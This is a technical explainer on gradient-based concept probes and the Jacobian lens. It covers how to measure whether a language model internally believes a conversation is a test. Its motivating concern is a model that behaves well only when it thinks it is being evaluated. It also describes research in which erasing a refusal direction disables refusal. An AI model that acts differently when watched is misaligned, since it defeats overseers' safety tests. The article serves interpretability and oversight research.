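# Reliability of gradient-based concept probes as measures of what a language model believes

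## What a gradient-based concept probe measures

A gradient-based concept probe is an interpretability technique for studying what a language model represents internally. A researcher picks a word that names a concept, calculates how the probability of that word would change if the numbers inside the model changed slightly, and treats the result as evidence about how the model represents the concept. The technique requires access to the model's weights but no further training and, in its simplest form, no labelled examples.

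One such question is whether a model believes its current conversation is a test. A model that behaves well only when it believes it is being tested would pass its safety tests and then misbehave in ordinary use, so the answer affects how much we can trust the tests. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of several Claude models, reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appear in a model's internal representations during safety evaluations, and that removing the representations of these words can reveal malicious tendencies.

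In a hypothetical case, a user asks a model to reconcile a company's accounts, and one of the files happens to explain how to switch off the audit log. A researcher adds the question "Is this a test?" at the end and measures the probability of "Yes" and "No" as the next word.

### From an activation to a gradient

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token position, a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, several thousand long in mid-sized models. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Researchers call the vector the residual stream, and they call its value at one layer and one position an activation. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies it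 by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns each logit $z_i$ into a probability, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

"Yes" and "No" are the label tokens here: their probabilities stand in for the concept. A convenient single number is the log-odds,

$$s = \log p_{\text{Yes}} - \log p_{\text{No}} = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}},$$

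where the sum in the softmax drops out because it is the same for both words. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2 and "No" 0.6 (invented numbers), $s$ is the logarithm of one third, about −1.10.

Now suppose that someone reaches into a middle layer and adds a small vector $\delta$ to the activation $h$. The change passes through all the later layers and shifts the log-odds. For a small enough $\delta$,

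$$s(h + \delta) \approx s(h) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad g = \frac{\partial s}{\partial h}.$$

The vector $g$ is the concept gradient. For each number in the activation, it has an entry giving the rate at which the log-odds change as that number increases and the others are held fixed. For example, if an entry were 0.5, raising the corresponding number by 0.2 would raise the log-odds by about 0.1, from −1.10 to −1.00. This approximation holds close to $h$ but may fail for large changes.

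In practice the measurement goes like this:

1. Run the model on the conversation with the query at the end, and store the activations.
2. Read the logits of "Yes" and "No" at the position where the answer would begin, and subtract one from the other to get $s$.
3. Backpropagate from $s$ to the chosen layer and token position. Backpropagation computes derivatives by working from a network's output back towards its input. Training uses it to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay as they are.
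4. Keep the vector $g$ that results at that layer and position.

The probe needs only one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass yields gradients for every layer and position it goes through, so the researcher has to choose which ones to use.

What the gradient measures depends heavily on the choice of layer. *MetaSteer* (2026) derives the limiting case. At the end of the network, where the unembedding matrix multiplies the activation directly, the log-odds are a linear function of that activation, and the gradient is the unembedding vector of "Yes" minus that of "No". This vector is the same for every conversation, so it contains information about the vocabulary but none about accounts or audit logs. Anything in $g$ that depends on the conversation comes from the layers between the chosen activation and the output.

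Token position also matters, because it determines whether the query can influence the activation. In these models each position draws only on earlier positions, so adding "Is this a test?" after a conversation changes the gradient at the conversation's last word but not the activation there. The activation at the last word of the query forms partly in response to the question, and may contain an assessment that the model would not have made unprompted.

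### Direction, length and inner product

Researchers do three different things with $g$, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

Researchers can use the direction of the gradient $g$ to steer the model. A small step along $g$ raises the log-odds of "Yes" more than any other step of the same size, so adding a multiple of $g$ to the activation should push the model towards "Yes". They can also use the gradient's length, $\|g\|$, as a measure of sensitivity, since it is the largest rise in log-odds, to first order, per unit of change in the activation. Or they can use its inner product with the activation, $g \cdot h$, as a readout of what is currently present. The inner product is positive when the activation already points in a direction that raises the log-odds of "Yes".

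An invented example shows how these can differ. Each activation has just two numbers, and only the second moves the model towards "Yes".

| Conversation (invented) | Activation $h$ | Gradient $g$ | Length of $g$ | $g \cdot h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | (4, −1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | (4, 3) | (0, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.15 |

All three gradients point the same way, so their direction can be used as a steering vector but doesn't distinguish the conversations. The gradients for A and B are equally long, although the activations lean opposite ways. Conversation C has the most of whatever the second number represents but the shortest gradient, which can happen under saturation, when the output has nearly stopped responding. The inner product is also lower for C than for A. Treating gradient length as the strength of the model's belief that the conversation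 is a test would therefore rank C lowest when it should rank highest.

The inner product has a natural interpretation, which also exposes a weakness. To first order, $g \cdot h$ is the amount by which the log-odds would fall if the whole activation shrank to zero. Shrinking it to zero is a very large change, though, and the linear approximation only covers small ones. There is also a trap near the output. Most transformers rescale the final activation to a standard size just before the unembedding, so that doubling the activation leaves the logits where they were. The derivative along the activation itself is then practically zero, and a gradient from just before the rescaling will have an inner product of about zero with the activation whatever the conversation is about. (The Jacobian lens, which reads activations with gradients averaged over many contexts, applies the rescaling separately.)

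### Steering vectors, difference-of-means vectors and linear probes

Three other kinds of vector turn up in the same papers, and the gradient is easy to confuse with each.

A steering vector is any vector added to a model's activations at runtime to push its output towards a concept or behaviour. It can come from any source, including a concept gradient.

A difference-of-means vector is the mean activation over examples with the concept minus the mean over examples without it. Its length is the distance between the two means. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) calls this the most widely used way of making a steering vector, and notes that it requires labelled data and a search for the best layer.

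A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict from activations whether a concept is present. Its weights form a vector $w$, and the score $w \cdot h$ determines which side of the boundary an activation $h$ falls on. Unlike a difference of means, $w$ can reflect how widely activations spread within each group, so it can point well away from the line between the two group averages. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a continuous range of directions between the difference of means and the probe's weights in three models. They found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was not the best one for steering.

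*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derives its direction for evaluation awareness from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one framing suggests real deployment and the other suggests an evaluation. The method reads the activation at the last token and uses no label word. The resulting vector records how activations differ between the two framings, whereas a concept gradient records how the later layers would respond to a change in the activation. The two vectors could mathematically be perpendicular.

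### Encoded, used, believed

Claims about what a model "represents" come in different strengths, and most disputes over probes are disputes about which strength the evidence supports.

The weakest claim is that the activation encodes the information, meaning that one could predict from it whether the conversation is a test. Activations carry information in this sense much as smoke carries information about fire, an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). A linear probe tests this claim directly. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) treat a probe that separates examples of a concept from unrelated ones as evidence that the model has learned the concept. That is reasonable, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a probe's accuracy measures whether information is available in the activations, not whether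 the model uses it.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, and evidence for this has to come from interventions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes one such test for representations of truth and falsity, in which researchers change the candidate representation, ask the model to judge statements, and see whether its performance systematically gets worse. In the accounting case, the claim would be that altering the "test" information changes what the model does about the audit log, or at least how it answers the query.

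Saying that a probe measures belief is an even stronger claim. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* argues that use is harder to establish for beliefs than for, say, the positions of pieces on a game board, because it requires a broader understanding of what the model is doing. The criteria for belief are contested, but on most accounts a belief must be something the model could get wrong, and it must guide more than the model's reply to one question.

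A gradient directly measures only one part of this, which is how changes to the activations would change the output that the researcher differentiated. In the earlier example, the activations consist of two numbers. If the first number perfectly records whether the conversation is a test, but no later layer uses it to answer the query, a linear probe would reach 100% accuracy and the gradient's first entry would be zero. If raising the second number would make the later layers answer "Yes", but no actual conversation ever changes that number, the gradient's second entry would be large even though the number encodes nothing. The size of a gradient is therefore poor evidence of whether the activations encode the information.

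Something close to the first of these situations does occur. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to keep a concept secret, and trained linear probes on their activations. In some settings the probes identified the concept almost perfectly, while the logit lens (which applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle layer) did not rank the concept's own token highly. Like the gradient, the logit lens depends on the concept's name, though it is not itself a gradient.

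A model can also use a property without the property's name appearing in the probe's readout. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model read the same passage after one of two questions, and it respected the grammar both times. When it was asked to predict the next word, it produced the required adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the Jacobian lens readout. When it was asked which part of speech would come next, adjective-related readouts appeared at three positions in the passage.

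Similarly, a model might handle the audit log with special care because the task is suspiciously neat, like an evaluation. If the computation behind that care doesn't affect its answer to "Is this a test?", the gradient of that answer would miss the influence on behavior that matters for safety. One could differentiate something else, such as the probability of the command that switches the log off, but that would measure the action, and linking it to the concept "test" would need separate evidence.

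### From image classifiers to refusal

Researchers used derivatives to interpret neural networks before large language models existed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of an image classifier's class score (the counterpart of a logit) with respect to every pixel. They reasoned from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any particular image a linear function approximates it, with the derivatives as its weights. A map of their sizes, called a saliency map, highlights the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. The maps contained information about where objects were. When used to locate objects in a 2013 competition, they gave an error rate of 46.4% without any location labels in training, compared with 29.9% for a winner trained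 on the localisation task. Textbooks still teach the method, though *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) warns that the raw maps tend to be noisy.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) measures a network's sensitivity to concepts by taking gradients with respect to hidden-layer activations instead of pixels. To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, the paper trains a linear classifier to distinguish the activations of striped images from those of random images. It calls the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards "striped", a concept activation vector. The inner product of this vector with the gradient of the "zebra" score is the rate at which the score rises as the activation moves in that direction. The paper reports the share of zebra images for which this rate is positive. The method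 uses the trained classifier to identify the concept and the gradient only to measure the concept's effect on the output, whereas a gradient of the score for the word "striped" would mix the concept with its effect.

Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times with fresh random images to check that the scores stayed consistent. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes further problems, with concept vectors that are inconsistent across layers or entangled with other concepts. *α-TCAV* (2026) attributes large variance in the score to counting only whether each rate is positive or negative.

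The closest precursor to the concept gradient in language models is a method for controlling the text they generate. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) took the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gave to a list of words on a topic such as science. For each new token, they moved the model's stored activations for the preceding text three to ten small steps along the gradient of that quantity. Human raters judged 46.9% of the resulting passages to be on topic, compared with 11.1% for the unmodified model. Related words outside the list also became more likely, which suggests that the steps affected something broader than the listed tokens.

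But Dathathri and colleagues also had to keep the modified model close to the original. They warn that without this constraint, the updates quickly produce unrealistic text like that seen with adversarial examples, which are inputs built to fool a network. The direction that increases a word's probability fastest can lead through internal states the model would rarely enter by itself, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting such a direction as the model's own concept.

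A more recent use of these probes is to look for causes. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) took the difference between a chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Erasing this direction from the activations disabled refusal, and adding it made the model refuse. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, which grew out of a two-week research sprint, looks for what produces this direction in Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model. The researchers projected the layer-15 activation at the last prompt token onto the refusal direction, then differentiated this projection with respect to the layer-5 activations. The projection replaces the label tokens, and the rest of the procedure is the same.

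To interpret the gradient, the researchers compared it with the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They tried three borderline prompts that the model was willing to answer. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the directions best aligned with the gradient concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while the directions most opposed to it concerned social gestures, farewells and greetings. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, the best-aligned directions included "scam" and "fake". When the researchers added some of the top directions to the layer-5 activations, the model refused. With "scam" added, it declined to explain how to scam people. Randomly chosen directions had a smaller effect on the refusal measurement.

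This result is fairly convincing evidence that a gradient can find concepts that change the model's behavior when steered, since the steering runs tested what the gradient predicted. It is weaker evidence of how the model interpreted the original request. The model had agreed to help with the hug, so the gradient picked out what would make it refuse, and the result doesn't show that the model took hugging to be sexual. The wording of the refusals adds little evidence because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, a model may refuse first and make up its reasons afterwards. The researchers list as limitations the arbitrary choice of layer 5, the hand-written prompts and the summing of gradients over all tokens.

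The premise that refusal has a single direction has also become less secure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes separate directions for different sets of refused requests. If refusal has several directions, the gradient of the projection onto one of them covers only part of it. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) finds, without using this gradient, a subset of earlier components whose outputs, when steered, reproduce the effect of steering the refusal direction itself. It is not yet known whether the gradient method would work on prompts that the model already refuses. The sprint's researchers suspect that it would do worse, because the refusal signal may already be saturated there, leaving little for the gradient to measure.

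## Choosing the quantity to differentiate and reading the size of its gradient

A researcher running a concept probe must first choose which number to differentiate. In the accounting case it could be the logit of "Yes", the logarithm of its probability, the log-odds of "Yes" against "No", or the total probability of several words that mean yes. The choice strongly affects the length of the gradient. With some of these targets, the gradient is shortest when the model is most confident.

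### The derivative of a log-probability

For a label token $k$, the softmax gives

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Suppose that one logit $z_i$ rises slightly. The first term changes only if $i$ is the label itself. The second term changes at the rate $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_i$. Collecting these rates for the whole vocabulary gives

$$\nabla_z \log p_k = \mathbf{1}_k - p,$$

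where $\mathbf{1}_k$ is the label's indicator vector (1 for the label, 0 for every other token) and $p$ is the vector of all the probabilities. If the model gives "Yes" 0.2, "No" 0.6 and "I" (as in "I can't tell") the remaining 0.2, all invented numbers, the gradient for "Yes" is (0.8, −0.6, −0.2).

This is the gradient at the logits, and the probe needs it at an earlier activation $h$. The chain rule carries it back through the Jacobian $J = \partial z / \partial h$, a table whose rows are the gradients of the individual logits with respect to $h$:

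$$\nabla_h \log p_k = J^\top(\mathbf{1}_k - p) = \nabla_h z_k - \sum_i p_i \nabla_h z_i.$$

So the gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the label's own logit minus an average over all the logits' gradients, weighted by probability. As $p_k$ approaches 1, the average comes to consist almost entirely of the label's own gradient, and the two terms cancel. Pulling out the shrinking factor makes this explicit:

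$$\nabla_h \log p_k = (1 - p_k)\, \nabla_h \log \frac{p_k}{1 - p_k}.$$

The log-odds of the label against all other tokens together is $\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$, where $p_k$ is the label's probability. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that its gradient with respect to the logits has a length between 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, however confident the model is. The log-probability's gradient has the same direction, but its length is at most about 0.0014 when $p_k$ is 0.999.

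For a single prompt, the factor $1 - p_k$ changes only the gradient's length. It is a bigger problem when summing gradients over many tokens or averaging them over many contexts, because the cases where the model was surest then get the least weight. Yu and colleagues ran into this problem when they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and used gradients to rank 1,000 training documents by their influence on an answer. In one example, a document that stated the fact ranked 582nd with gradients of the log-probability and first with gradients of the log-odds. These gradients were taken with respect to the model's weights, but the factor arises at the logits, so it affects gradients with respect to activations in the same way.

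### Saturation in numbers

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, "Yes" and "No", and its log-odds for "Yes" are $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation and the vector $w$ has length 2. Moving the activation one unit along $w$ raises the log-odds by exactly 2 from each of three different starting points. If $p$ is the probability of "Yes", the gradient of $\log p$ has length $2(1-p)$ and the gradient of $p$ has length $2p(1-p)$. Because the step has length 1 and follows the gradient, each length is also the first-order prediction of the change in that quantity.

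| $p$ of "Yes" at the start | Rise in $\log p$, predicted | Rise in $\log p$, actual | Rise in $p$, predicted | Rise in $p$, actual | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.94 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 2 |

The activation has the same influence on the answer in every row, but the log-probability's gradient is 99 times as large in the first row as in the last, where the model is nearly certain. At $p = 0.5$, a step of this size also raises the log-probability by only slightly more than half the amount its gradient predicts, and at $p = 0.99$ by less than half.

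Switching to log-odds solves both problems here, but only because the log-odds in this example are linear in the activation. In a real model, they are linear only at the very end of the network. Using them avoids saturation in the final softmax but not in earlier layers. A short log-odds gradient in a middle layer can therefore still mean that the later layers have stopped responding, as with conversation C in the earlier table. Yu and colleagues similarly note that their bound guarantees a minimum length only at the logits, and that extending it further back would need an extra assumption about the Jacobian.

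### What each target cancels and what it lets in

A target's gradient reflects anything that changes the target, even if it is unrelated to tests. The next table lists how fast three targets change when some of the logits change at a rate of one, using the same invented probabilities as before (0.2 for "Yes", 0.6 for "No", 0.2 for "I").

| What happens to the logits | Logit of "Yes" | Log-probability of "Yes" | Log-odds of "Yes" against "No" |
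|---|---|---|---|
| Every logit rises | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes" and "No" both rise | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "I" falls | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "No" falls | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| "Yes" rises | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The single logit is the least selective of the three quantities. Adding 1 to every logit raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 but does not change the model's behavior, so the gradient of this logit can contain a large component that raises many words' logits at once. The log-probability removes that component, but it still responds to anything that makes a one-word answer more likely or suppresses an unrelated competing word. The two-label log-odds cancel both effects.

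*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares the same targets for a related experiment, in which researchers replace an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from a similar prompt and measure how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, partly because a transformer builds its output by adding vectors together. A component that adds 2 to a logit also adds 2 to the logit difference, but it might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

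They also warn that the target can give a false positive. Because it is a difference, it can rise when the model gets worse at one answer without getting better at the other. In the accounting case, the model leans towards "No", with log-odds of −1.10. Anything that damages the model and flattens its probabilities would pull the log-odds up towards zero, which would look like a move towards "test". Looking at the two labels separately avoids this mistake and, for a gradient, takes one more backward pass. The log-odds also don't cancel influences that push "Yes" and "No" apart for reasons unrelated to tests, such as a general tendency to agree with the user, so the prompts and labels have to be chosen to control for them.

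Summing the probabilities of several labels reduces the dependence on any one word. Let $P$ be the total probability of a set of labels. Working through the softmax derivative as before gives

$$\nabla P = P(1-P)\, \nabla \log \frac{P}{1-P},$$

so this gradient shrinks at both ends, when the model almost never uses the labels and when it almost always does. Within the set, each label's logit counts in proportion to its current probability. If "Yes" has 0.19 and "Correct" has 0.01, the sum is in practice a measurement of "Yes". Anything that raises a common label for its own reasons also raises the total.

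Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, use this target to study why some directions steer a model and others don't. They split the first-order effect of a steering direction into three factors: how much the direction moves the output at all, how much room the labels' total probability $P$ has to move ($\sqrt{P(1-P)}$), and how well the direction points towards the labels. In tests on four models and 50 concepts, the steering effect was 95% smaller where the second factor was low. This is partly because they measured the effect in probability, and raising the log-odds by 2 takes a probability of 0.001 only to about 0.007. But they also found that, as long as the text stayed fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. A label that starts with negligible probability is therefore a poor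 target, because moderate interventions rarely make it likely.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) reports differences in probability alongside differences in logits, because they always lie between −1 and 1 and are easier to compare across prompts when the total probability on the candidate answers varies widely. When a question has many right answers, such as every year later than a given one, it sums the probability over the whole set. Probability seems sensible for describing what an intervention did to the output, but it isn't a good target for comparing gradient lengths, because its gradient contains the factor $P(1-P)$.

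The choice of quantity can change an experiment's conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the same layers of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and scored the results by both probability and logit difference. For one kind of altered prompt, the ratio measuring how strongly the subject's last word stood out was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. A sensible default is to differentiate the two-label log-odds, report both labels' probabilities beside the result, and repeat the measurement with another target to check whether the conclusion holds.

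### Why the gradient is only local

Even with a well-chosen target, the gradient is a slope at one point. The next term in the expansion measures how quickly the slope itself changes:

$$s(h + \delta) \approx s(h) + g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $s$. Several parts of a transformer contribute to it.

The size of the gradient depends partly on normalization, the rescaling that every layer applies to the activation before using it. Just before the final rescaling, doubling the activation $h$ leaves the logits unchanged, so adding $\delta$ to $2h$ has the same effect as adding $\delta/2$ to $h$. The gradient at $2h$ is therefore half as long as at $h$, although the model gives the same answer at both points.

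Attention is another source of curvature. Each attention head weights every earlier position by putting a set of scores through a softmax, which saturates like the one at the output. Suppose that a head at the end of "Is this a test?" gives the passage about the audit log a weight of 0.001 (an invented number). The derivative of the weight with respect to its score is then also about 0.001, so the gradient through this route is close to zero. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that the score has to rise by about $\log(1/\alpha)$ before a weight $\alpha$ becomes large, which is 6.9 here. That rise would bring the weight to about one half, and the passage might then determine the answer. *AtP* (2024) traces false negatives in gradient-based estimates to this kind of saturation. It corrects for them by recomputing the attention softmax exactly and using the linear approximation only for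 what comes after it.

Normalization, attention and the activation functions of many current models all amount to multiplying the input by a matrix that depends on the input. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden froze these matrices at their values for one text, and the resulting linear map reproduced the model's final vector for that text with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. The map was accurate only at that exact input, so every new text needed a new one. The ordinary Jacobian, which includes the changes in the matrices, failed to reproduce the output even for the original text. The readout $g \cdot h$ therefore generally doesn't equal the log-odds that the model computes.

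The best measurements of how large the errors are in practice come from attribution patching, which estimates the result of activation patching as $g \cdot \delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two activations. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared these estimates with the true effects of the patches. For the outputs of single attention heads, the median error was between 4% and 7% in four small models. For the whole residual stream, it was 42% in GPT-2 Small and 45% in Pythia-410M. The residual stream figures are the relevant ones here because concept gradients are usually taken with respect to the residual stream. These figures are for the jump from one prompt's activation to another's, and a smaller step should give a smaller error.

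Zhang and Wang used a log-probability as their target, but the final softmax seems to cause only a little of the error. When they varied the target for neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the error was 33% for a single logit, 39% for a logit difference and 41% for the log-probability, with overlapping confidence intervals. The choice of target thus matters more for what the gradient measures than for how far one can extrapolate from it. They also found that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature of the network after it, so one can't tell whether a component's gradient is reliable by looking at that component alone.

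Shafran and Geva report a more encouraging result. They used the Jacobian to predict how far the whole output distribution would shift when they moved an activation along random directions, at 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128. The predictions closely tracked the observed shifts at 60% of the models' depth. This supports using gradients to judge which directions the later layers respond to. It gives weaker support for trusting a predicted change in one pair of labels, because errors about which words gain or lose probability can cancel in an overall measure.

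### Checking against finite steps

The simplest way to check a gradient $g$ is to add $\varepsilon v$ to the activation, where $v$ is $g$ scaled to length 1, rerun the later layers, and compare the change in log-odds with the predicted change, $\varepsilon \|g\|$. Each check requires one forward pass and no backward pass.

The step size determines what the check tests. A very small step mainly tests whether the code computes the gradient for the right layer, position and target. If the step is too small, rounding in low-precision arithmetic swamps the difference being measured. A step comparable to the distance between activations from two real conversations tests whether the gradient predicts the effects of changes that the model might actually undergo. Testing a range of step sizes gives a dose-response curve, which needs control directions for comparison.

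A step forward and a step back are worth measuring separately, because the usual numerical method halves the difference between the two results, which cancels the curvature term. In the invented model at $p = 0.5$, a unit step forward raises $\log p$ by 0.57 and a unit step back lowers it by 1.43. Half the difference between the resulting values is exactly 1.00, which matches the gradient, though neither step alone changes $\log p$ by close to that amount.

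For a single gradient these checks take almost no compute, but a study may involve thousands of gradients. Zhang and Wang propose deciding which ones to check with a score that divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the first-order estimate, $|\delta^\top H \delta| / (2\,|g \cdot \delta|)$. The score takes one extra backward pass and doesn't require the full matrix $H$. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score can therefore pick out candidates for an exact check but shouldn't replace it.

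Adding the curvature term to the estimate often helps too. It reduced the median error for the residual stream to about 14% in both models. But on one task it raised the error for Pythia-410M from 22% to 47%, because the activations were too far apart for a second-order formula.

Checking a few gradient estimates at random may make them look more accurate than they are, because the errors can be very uneven. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), which uses a small number of real interventions to correct the remaining gradient estimates, found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error on its test data. A random sample could easily miss all four, so it is better to check first the gradients that the conclusion depends on most.

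### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with an average of slopes. The researcher chooses a second activation $h_0$, the baseline, and computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the straight line from $h_0$ to $h$. In the limit of many points,

$$s(h) - s(h_0) = \int_0^1 \nabla s\big(h_0 + t(h - h_0)\big) \cdot (h - h_0)\, dt.$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the gradient along a path between two states gives the exact change in the output, however curved the function is. Integrating also reduces the effect of saturation, because a path from an uncertain state to a confident one passes through the region where the output is sensitive to changes in the state.

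The result then depends on the baseline. In the invented model, the log-probability's gradient has length 0.02 at the activation where $p = 0.99$. The average length along a path to that activation is 1.00 if the path starts from an activation with $p = 0.01$, and 0.30 if it starts from one with $p = 0.5$. All three numbers are correct, but each average describes the difference between the baseline and the current state, while 0.02 measures how sensitive the model is in its current state.

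Zero is a common baseline but a poor one for residual-stream activations. As an activation grows from zero towards $h$, normalization keeps the input to the next computation almost constant from the start. Just before the final normalization, practically all of the change happens in a tiny first part of the path, which ten evenly spaced points would miss. An average activation is a safer baseline. For the accounting case, the most informative baseline is probably the activation from the same conversation with the audit log passage swapped for a dull one, because the total then measures how much that passage changed the log-odds through this activation. Even so, the points between the baseline and $h$ don't correspond to any text, and the model may behave oddly there.

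No baseline always makes the gradient most accurate. Zhang and Wang measured the ordinary first-order error on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. In GPT-2, the median error was 13% when they replaced activations with zeros and 5% when they used activations from another prompt. In Pythia-410M, zeros gave the smaller error, at 9% compared with 13% for another prompt.

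The compute required depends on how many activations one integrates. For one activation at one layer, ten points require only ten forward and ten backward passes. Treating each of the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B separately takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days for a single task. Moving all the heads along their paths together takes far less compute, but each head's score then includes its interactions with the others.

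Ten points reduced the error on the five most influential heads from 18% to 3% for GPT-2 on that task. For Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, the error fell only from 52% to 41%. The remaining errors may not be due only to using too few points. On the task where the curvature correction had failed, the error was 17% with ten points and 18% with 35, although the theorem implies that it should go to zero as points are added. Researchers who use integrated gradients should therefore compare the total with the actual difference $s(h) - s(h_0)$, which takes only two forward passes to compute.

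When ten backward passes are too many, a single gradient at the midpoint of the path is a good compromise. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that midpoint gradients closely estimated the true effect of swapping the whole activation. In the invented model, the unit step from $p = 0.5$ raises $\log p$ by 0.57. The midpoint gradient predicts a rise of 0.54, while the gradient at the starting point predicts 1.00.

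### When gradient lengths are comparable

A gradient's length measures the change in the target per unit of activation, so two lengths are comparable only if they have the same target and unit.

Gradient lengths can't be compared directly between layers, because the scale of the activations differs. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) asked Llama3.2-3B the same questions in 12 different phrasings. The log-probability gradients were longer in the early layers than in the late ones, while the distance between the activations for two phrasings grew with depth from nearly zero to about 70. The product of the two, which is an upper limit on the first-order change in log-probability, also increased with depth. The product therefore suggests that the model is most sensitive in the late layers, although gradient length alone would suggest the early ones.

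Units differ even more between models. If a transformer's embedding table and layers wrote ten times their usual output into the residual stream, the model would give practically the same answer to every prompt, because every layer normalizes the stream before reading it. But all its residual-stream gradients would be a tenth as long. Trained models differ in scale too. When Zhang and Wang replaced a word in the prompt, the median change in an attention head's output had length 0.73 in GPT-2 and 4.81 in Gemma-2-2B.

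Multiplying each length by a typical distance between activations removes this arbitrary scale, but it gives only an upper limit on the change in the output. The change reaches that limit if the activations differ exactly along the gradient, which they rarely will. Shafran and Geva found that the output was sensitive mainly to roughly 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, and that these directions varied with the context. The inner product $g \cdot \delta$ for a specified change $\delta$ in the activations is more informative than either length.

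Researchers may compare raw gradient lengths across prompts if the target is the log-odds and the model, layer, token position and label pair stay the same. Finite steps of one fixed size must also change the log-odds in about the same ratio as the gradient lengths. Even then, a longer gradient means only that the answer is easier to move. Across layers or models, researchers should compare changes in log-odds instead. To do this, they should make the same edit to the conversation in each case, such as replacing the passage on the audit log, patch in the resulting activation, and report the measured change next to $g \cdot \delta$.

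## Averaging gradients over many contexts: the Jacobian lens

A gradient taken from one conversation describes only how the later layers respond in that conversation. In the accounting case, the gradient for the word "test" depends partly on the concept and partly on how the user phrased the request and what the model was about to write. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages such gradients over many unrelated texts, which leaves mostly what they have in common. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the method and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

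### From one Jacobian to an average

The researchers built the lens as follows:

1. They ran the model on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from data similar to its pretraining data, and stored the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. For each layer $\ell$ and position $t$, they backpropagated from the final residual stream at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. Each pair of positions has its own Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the final activation changes with each number in the earlier one.
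3. They averaged these tables over the pairs of positions in a text, and then over the texts.
4. They multiplied the average by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gave one vector for every token in the vocabulary.

The average from step 3 is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\, t' \geq t,\, \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Let $u_k$ be the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $k$. This row is the same in every context, so it can move inside the average:

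$$v_k = J_\ell^\top u_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\, (u_k \cdot h_{\text{final},t'})}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

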